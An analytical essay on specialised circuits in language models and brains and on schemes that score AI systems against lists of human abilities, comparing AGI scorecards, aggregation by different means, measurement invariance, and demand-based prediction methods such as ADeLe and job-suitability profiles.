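Specialisation in the brain could be a way to save energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and if each kind of task has its own neurons, fewer have to be active at once. Language models also specialise, even though their training doesn't penalise the use of more neurons. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that specialisation doesn't require pressure to save energy. This conclusion is sound, but saving energy could still be one of the causes of specialisation in brains.

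Han and colleagues suggest that language models develop separate circuits because computations would otherwise interfere with each other. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require deduction, guesses about motives and knowledge of how bullets travel, all at once. If the same neurons represented all of these, the signals could get mixed up. Interference can also occur during learning, since a change that improves one ability may damage another that uses the same neurons. Interference would be a better reason than Simon's parable of the watchmakers to expect separate parts in a language model.

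Nobody has shown that interference caused the specialisation in these models. A simpler possibility is that the tasks need different information. A neuron that detects plurals doesn't help in deciding whether a chain will float, so the two circuits could be separate even if combining them would do no harm. Han and colleagues also cite a model that reasoned about as well as before when its developers built in brain-like specialisation. If interference were a serious problem, we might expect an improvement, unless ordinary training had already separated the circuits enough.

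Researchers could test whether interference during processing contributes to the separation of circuits by training identical networks on the same tasks, mixed to different degrees. If it does, circuits should separate more when a single text requires several kinds of reasoning.

Han and colleagues compare models and brains to unrelated species that evolved the same trait, such as wings in bats and birds. But models and brains are not fully independent, because language models learn from text that people wrote. That text may already separate physical and social subjects in ways that a model can pick up.

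### Separate circuits and correlated scores

Benchmark scores can correlate strongly across models even if each model uses separate circuits for different abilities. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model score 50, 70 and 90 on both grammar and physics, and the grammar and physics circuits in each model share no neurons. Disabling the physics circuit lowers each model's physics score by 16 points, to 34, 54 and 74, and leaves its grammar score unchanged. The grammar and physics scores correlate perfectly before and after. Larger models, more data and better training can improve many separate circuits at once, so scores on different abilities can rise together.

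Shared neurons could also produce correlations, as in Thomson's sampling model, but the top neurons overlap too little to explain most of the correlation between benchmarks. Two tasks from different domains that share 117 of their 2,000 top neurons would correlate at 117 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.06, if every neuron varied independently and mattered equally. Epoch AI found a far higher correlation between benchmarks in different categories. Most of that correlation must come from something else, such as less important neurons or the resources developers put into the whole model.

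Models' scores on different kinds of reasoning may rise and fall together partly because of components that circuit studies tend to miss. Kean and Boix-Adsera describe work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who identified a set of representations that models use for flexible reasoning on many subjects but don't need for routine processing. If this shared system works better in some models than in others, those models should score higher on many kinds of reasoning, even if each kind also has its own neurons.

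Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *UniCog*, argue that most of what models use for reasoning is shared. They compared variants of maths problems, such as paraphrases and versions with a missing condition, and found that any two variants activated 82% to 97% of the same internal dimensions. But they measured these dimensions in a separate model trained to imitate the others' answers, which gives only weak evidence about how the original models work. All the problems were also mathematical, so the study provides little evidence about whether mathematics shares a mechanism with grammar or social reasoning.

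A better test would combine circuit analysis with training experiments. If shared neurons explain the correlations between benchmarks, then the more the circuits for two tasks overlap, the more training a model on one task should improve its performance on the other.

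## Scoring AI systems against lists of human abilities

Several groups have turned lists of human abilities into scorecards for AI. They want to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. A system's score depends on which abilities are on the list, how researchers test each one, and how they combine the results.

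### Ten domains worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the hierarchy of abilities that psychologists derived from people's test scores. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, so a system with every ability on the list scores 100%.

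| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding patterns, and inferring a hidden rule from feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly stating false facts |
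| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Mostly perception and spatial puzzles |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music and voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and simple sums |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

The memory storage tests measure whether a system keeps what it learns. For example, a user might ask it to summarise the end of a story they showed it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models zero. They argue that developers often hide such gaps by making up for them with other strengths. For example, developers may use a large context window in place of lasting memory, or web search in place of reliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues consider using the context window this way inefficient and unsuitable for tasks that build on weeks of experience.

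The scheme describes tasks rather than setting fixed questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% total dates from 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since.

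When every domain has the same weight, some abilities still count more than others. Three of the ten domains are kinds of memory, so memory is worth 30 points, while theory of mind is worth two. If we average the three memory domains into one and weight the eight resulting domains equally, GPT-5's total rises to 65%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

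### Comparing systems with a sample of people

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme with ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites of several basic ones.

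To score a system, researchers would give it many tasks for each faculty, keep the questions private, and have an independent group check the results. A large sample of adults would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample would represent the population in traits such as age and sex, but include only people with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms.

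Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical systems. They think public benchmarks are too easy to contaminate and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. So their scheme is a plan for measurement, unlike the 2025 scheme, which has produced scores.

Percentiles clearly show how a system compares with people, but they work badly for abilities that nearly everyone has. Suppose 95% of people answer every question on a test of everyday physics correctly. A system that gets 99% of the questions right can outperform at most 5% of people, even though it does almost as well as the other 95%.

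Scoring above the human median on all ten faculties is a much higher standard than being an average person, and few people would meet it. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If the scores followed a normal distribution and every pair correlated at 0.5, one person in 11 would be.

### Where the lists put the same ability

A third list comes from Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*. It has 14 domains and 91 narrower skills, in three layers. The "primitive" layer holds abilities that appear early in life and support many others, the "constructed" layer builds on them, and the "integrative" layer coordinates the rest. The three lists treat the same five abilities quite differently:

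| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Mainly reading and writing, with speech under auditory processing | Understanding under perception, production under generation | Two domains, one for literal meaning and one for use in context |
| Tool use | No entry | Under generation | No entry |
| Memory | Three domains | One faculty, with working memory under executive functions | One primitive domain, which includes working memory |
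| Counterfactual thought | No entry | No entry | Part of causal reasoning |
| Theory of mind | Under reasoning | Under social cognition | A domain of its own |

These placements affect the scores. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten for reasoning, including two out of two for theory of mind. If theory of mind were classified elsewhere, GPT-5's reasoning score would be five out of eight. Someone comparing "reasoning" across two scorecards could mistake this difference in classification for a difference between systems.

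Some differences follow from what each group wanted to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues treat web search as a way of hiding poor recall, so awarding points for it would be odd. Burnell and colleagues include actions on the world, so it is natural for them to include tool use. The groups also disagree about which abilities are parts of others. Predicting where Sally will look for her marble requires reasoning and is also a social ability, so theory of mind can reasonably be placed under either.

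Even within a single list, abilities can overlap. Fang and colleagues separate theory of mind from "social reasoning and interaction", but the second domain includes inferring another person's perspective and reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. They used language models to label 15,934 AI papers by the abilities they studied. Sixty-two papers directly studied both domains, compared with about two expected if the topics were independent. This suggests that researchers don't find the two easy to separate, though it isn't evidence about how the abilities themselves work.

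In the same survey, about 22% of the papers directly studied the literal meaning of language, but only 0.7% studied theory of mind. A scorecard built from existing tests would therefore measure some abilities much more thoroughly than others.

### Turning a profile into one number

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to adding up the scores because strengths can then offset severe weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem. On their scale, a system could score 90% with no lasting memory.

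Other kinds of average allow less compensation. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another. The arithmetic mean is 0.5. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 0.3. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, which gives 2 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.18. All three belong to one family. For scores *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>,

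*M*<sub>p</sub> = ((*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *x*<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) ÷ *n*)<sup>1/p</sup>

The arithmetic mean has *p* = 1, the harmonic mean has *p* = −1, and the geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0. Lower values of *p* give more weight to the weakest scores. Fourati proposes averaging *M*<sub>p</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, so that the result does not depend on a single choice of *p*.

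GPT-5's profile, in the order of the table of domains, is 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The zero for memory storage makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are. It also makes the harmonic mean impossible to calculate directly, though the mean approaches zero as the lowest score does. Fourati avoids such collapses by replacing zeros with a small positive number, 0.000001. This table shows the effect of replacing the zero with different values:

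| Value used for memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 0.000001 | 57% | 15% | 0.001% | 23% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 31% | 1% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 49% | 37% | 48% |

No test of memory storage could distinguish a score of 0.000001 from one of 0.001, but using 0.001 instead doubles the geometric mean. The geometric mean is therefore most sensitive to the score we know least about. Fourati's measure changes less because it also includes averages that stay above zero when one score is zero. However, it depends on the range of *p*. If the range were 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, the measure would be about 45% with a floor of 0.000001.

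Fourati reports 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, using a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%. As support, he points out that these figures are closer to the models' scores on difficult reasoning benchmarks than the arithmetic means are. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on one benchmark, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on another. This is weak support, because a benchmark's designers can raise or lower typical scores by changing how hard the questions are.

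The stronger argument for limiting compensation is that many tasks need several abilities at once. A system that can't remember yesterday's instructions may fail at a month-long project however well it reasons. But a severe weakness in one ability doesn't necessarily rule out general intelligence. Someone deaf from birth could score zero for auditory processing, which would make their geometric mean zero even with full marks for everything else. Fourati also cites the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different cognitive tests to correlate positively, as evidence that abilities depend on each other. Correlated scores don't show that each ability is necessary for the rest, and the amnesic patient H.M., for example, kept a normal IQ.

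The same choice arises within each domain. GPT-5's seven points for reasoning are the sum of five narrower scores, one of which is zero. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would reduce its reasoning score from 70% to 19%, and an unweighted one to 5%. A single number can still be useful for tracking one kind of progress, but the right mean depends on whether the tasks of interest allow strengths to make up for weaknesses, so people who use AI systems for different purposes may need different means.

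### Does the same score mean the same ability?

All these calculations assume that a score measures the same thing in people and machines. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. A test has it if two test-takers with equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to:

P(correct | ability, person) = P(correct | ability, machine)

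Suppose a theory-of-mind test contains ten well-known stories and ten new ones. A person gets seven of each right. A language model gets all ten well-known stories right, because similar ones were in its training data, but only four of the new ones. Both score 14 out of 20, but the person will probably do better on the next new story. Researchers can detect such problems by checking whether the same questions are hard for people and models.

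Besides the problem of memorised answers, an AI system can do well on a harder test and still fail an easier one. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for writing but none for a simpler test of letters, with questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". We would expect any person who writes well to pass the simpler test. They attribute GPT-4's result partly to the way language models receive text, in chunks that are usually longer than a letter.

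Speed is another example, because an AI system's speed at simple tasks, unlike a person's, depends partly on its chips and network connection. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed ten points, so a faster computer could raise a model's AGI score without changing any of its answers. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties for this reason, though they recommend measuring it separately.

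Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, argue that human test batteries are generally a poor fit for AI. The tests are short, their questions or close copies are probably in the training data, and their designers assumed an adult human test-taker. The ADeLe Team, researchers who developed a rival method, adds that the structure of human abilities comes from a stable population, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months. As with people, factor analysis will miss any ability that all models of one generation have or all lack.

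Both schemes address the worry about memorised questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions and using new ones that test the same thing. Burnell and colleagues would keep the questions secret and vary their format. These are good remedies, but they do less about the other differences, because a secret question about missing letters would still be unusually hard for a model that receives text in chunks.

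Burnell and colleagues defend using a list of human abilities by saying that they score what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. They accept that some human abilities may not matter for machines and that machines may have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. Their defense is reasonable, since addition by calculator is still addition. But a test contains only a sample of the tasks that an ability covers. Psychologists know from long experience which human scores predict success on the rest, and researchers have to establish this again for machines.

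Hendrycks and colleagues need more evidence, because they say they are investigating whether AI systems have the underlying narrow abilities that people have. Scores can't show that unless the tests work the same way for AI systems as they do for people.

### Rating what each task demands

One way to find out whether a list of abilities suits AI systems is to use it to predict what they will get right. In 2026, Lexin Zhou and colleagues published such a method, called ADeLe (short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels"), in *Nature*. It works as follows:

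1. Experts choose a list of demands that tasks can make, such as attention, reasoning or knowledge of a science. The current list has 18.
2. For each demand, they write a guide that describes low, medium and high levels, with examples.
3. A language model uses the guides to rate every question in a large collection of benchmarks.
4. Researchers give the questions to an AI system and find out how its success falls as each demand rises.
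5. They compare the resulting profile with the demands of a new question to predict whether the system will answer it correctly.

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. According to the ADeLe Team, nine of 14 benchmarks, including one named "Reasoning", had no overlap between the demands they were supposed to measure and those they did measure. The highest overlap among the 14 was 40%.

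The ADeLe Team reports how well the method predicted whether 15 language models would answer questions correctly. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that the method gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that a model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

| | Lowest | Average of 15 models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
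| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The small drop on unfamiliar tasks is the most encouraging result, since a method that had only learned the quirks of particular benchmarks should do much worse on others. The models were fairly old, ranging from two simple text predictors to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that the method needs updating for the stronger models and agents that followed. The measure also checks only whether the predictions are in the right order, so a method could give every question twice its true chance of failure and still score well.

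Predictions based on 18 ratings can be accurate even if a model doesn't have 18 separate abilities. Questions that are hard in one way are often hard in others, so much of the accuracy could come from each question's overall difficulty. The ADeLe Team says that one of the ratings, the time a person would need for the task, was very predictive by itself, but that adding the others improved the predictions substantially. The size of that improvement, rather than the overall accuracy, is the evidence for using a profile instead of a single score. In Zhu's factor analysis of language models, the comparable gain was small.

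The ADeLe Team criticises both human-based schemes for having no general scales of demand, which it says makes them less able to predict or explain success. The schemes do currently lack such scales, but their abilities could also serve as a list of demands. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of list matters little, as long as researchers use results from real models to select the useful parts. If several lists predict about equally well, accurate predictions can show that a list is useful, but not that it is the only correct one.

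### Matching profiles to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues extended this method to cover work. They started with 18 basic abilities, such as working memory, planning and theory of mind, and had two language models rate how much of each ability was needed to answer about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks. The two models' ratings hardly agreed for attention or for remembering to do things later, so the researchers dropped both abilities.

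The other 16 abilities raised a different problem. Difficult questions tended to require many of them at once, so when a system failed, it was hard to tell which ability it lacked. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged the 16 into eight groups. These groups depend on the questions used and may not reflect divisions between the abilities themselves. Two abilities could rely on completely separate mechanisms, but questions that always require both can't separate them.

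To estimate a system's profile, the researchers compare its level on each ability with the level that a question demands. The difference is a margin, which is positive if the system has more than enough. They then combine the margins in a way that gives extra weight to the lowest:

*z* = *a* − ln(average of *e*<sup>−margin</sup>)

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−z</sup>)

They estimate a single constant, *a*, for all the systems together. If *a* is 0 and a system's margin is 2 in language and −1 in planning, then on a question that requires both, *z* is about −0.36 and the chance of a correct answer is 41%. If language could fully make up for planning, *z* would be the average margin of 0.5 and the chance would be 62%. If only the weaker ability counted, the chance would be 27%. How far a strong ability can make up for a weak one therefore affects results on individual tasks as well as the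 AGI scores.

Prunty and colleagues checked the method on 20 simulated systems whose profiles they already knew. Its estimates of the systems' relative strengths had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. But they had simulated the answers with the same equations they used to estimate the profiles, so this result does not show that real systems follow those equations.

They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six had similar profiles, with high levels for factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and low levels for planning, working out how objects and actions can achieve a goal, and keeping track of objects out of sight. The researchers defined the levels separately for each ability and say that level four for working memory is not necessarily equivalent to level four for theory of mind, so some of the unevenness may come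 from the rating guides. The raw scores differ less, with the systems correctly answering 59% of the questions that involved factual knowledge and 46% of those that involved keeping track of objects.

For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees in six kinds of work each chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five abilities they thought it needed most. Suitability for an activity is a geometric mean of the system's ability levels, weighted by these points.

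In principle, a profile can be much more useful than a single score for choosing a system for a particular job. Suppose system A has a level of 4 for planning and 16 for language, and system B has 8 for both. For a job that is 70% planning and 30% language, A scores 4<sup>0.7</sup> × 16<sup>0.3</sup> = 6.1 and B scores 8, so B is the better choice. If the weights are reversed, A scores 10.6 and B still scores 8.

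Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for all 18 activities, and it would also have ranked first on a single overall score. The order of the systems barely changed between activities, although GPT-4o mini did somewhat better than usual at building rapport. One reason is that employees gave most of their points to the same few abilities, including planning, language and memory, for nearly every activity. Another is that the questions were in text and the models had no tools. Tests with more images, long projects and tool use might separate the systems more.

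People may also be wrong about which abilities they use, especially automatic ones, and an AI system may do the same work differently. Prunty and colleagues haven't yet compared their scores with how well the systems perform real jobs. The scores also don't show how likely a system is to succeed, because employees rated how much each ability matters, not how much of it the work requires. The researchers recommend using the scores to decide which uses of AI to try out, much as an employer might use an aptitude test before a probationary period.
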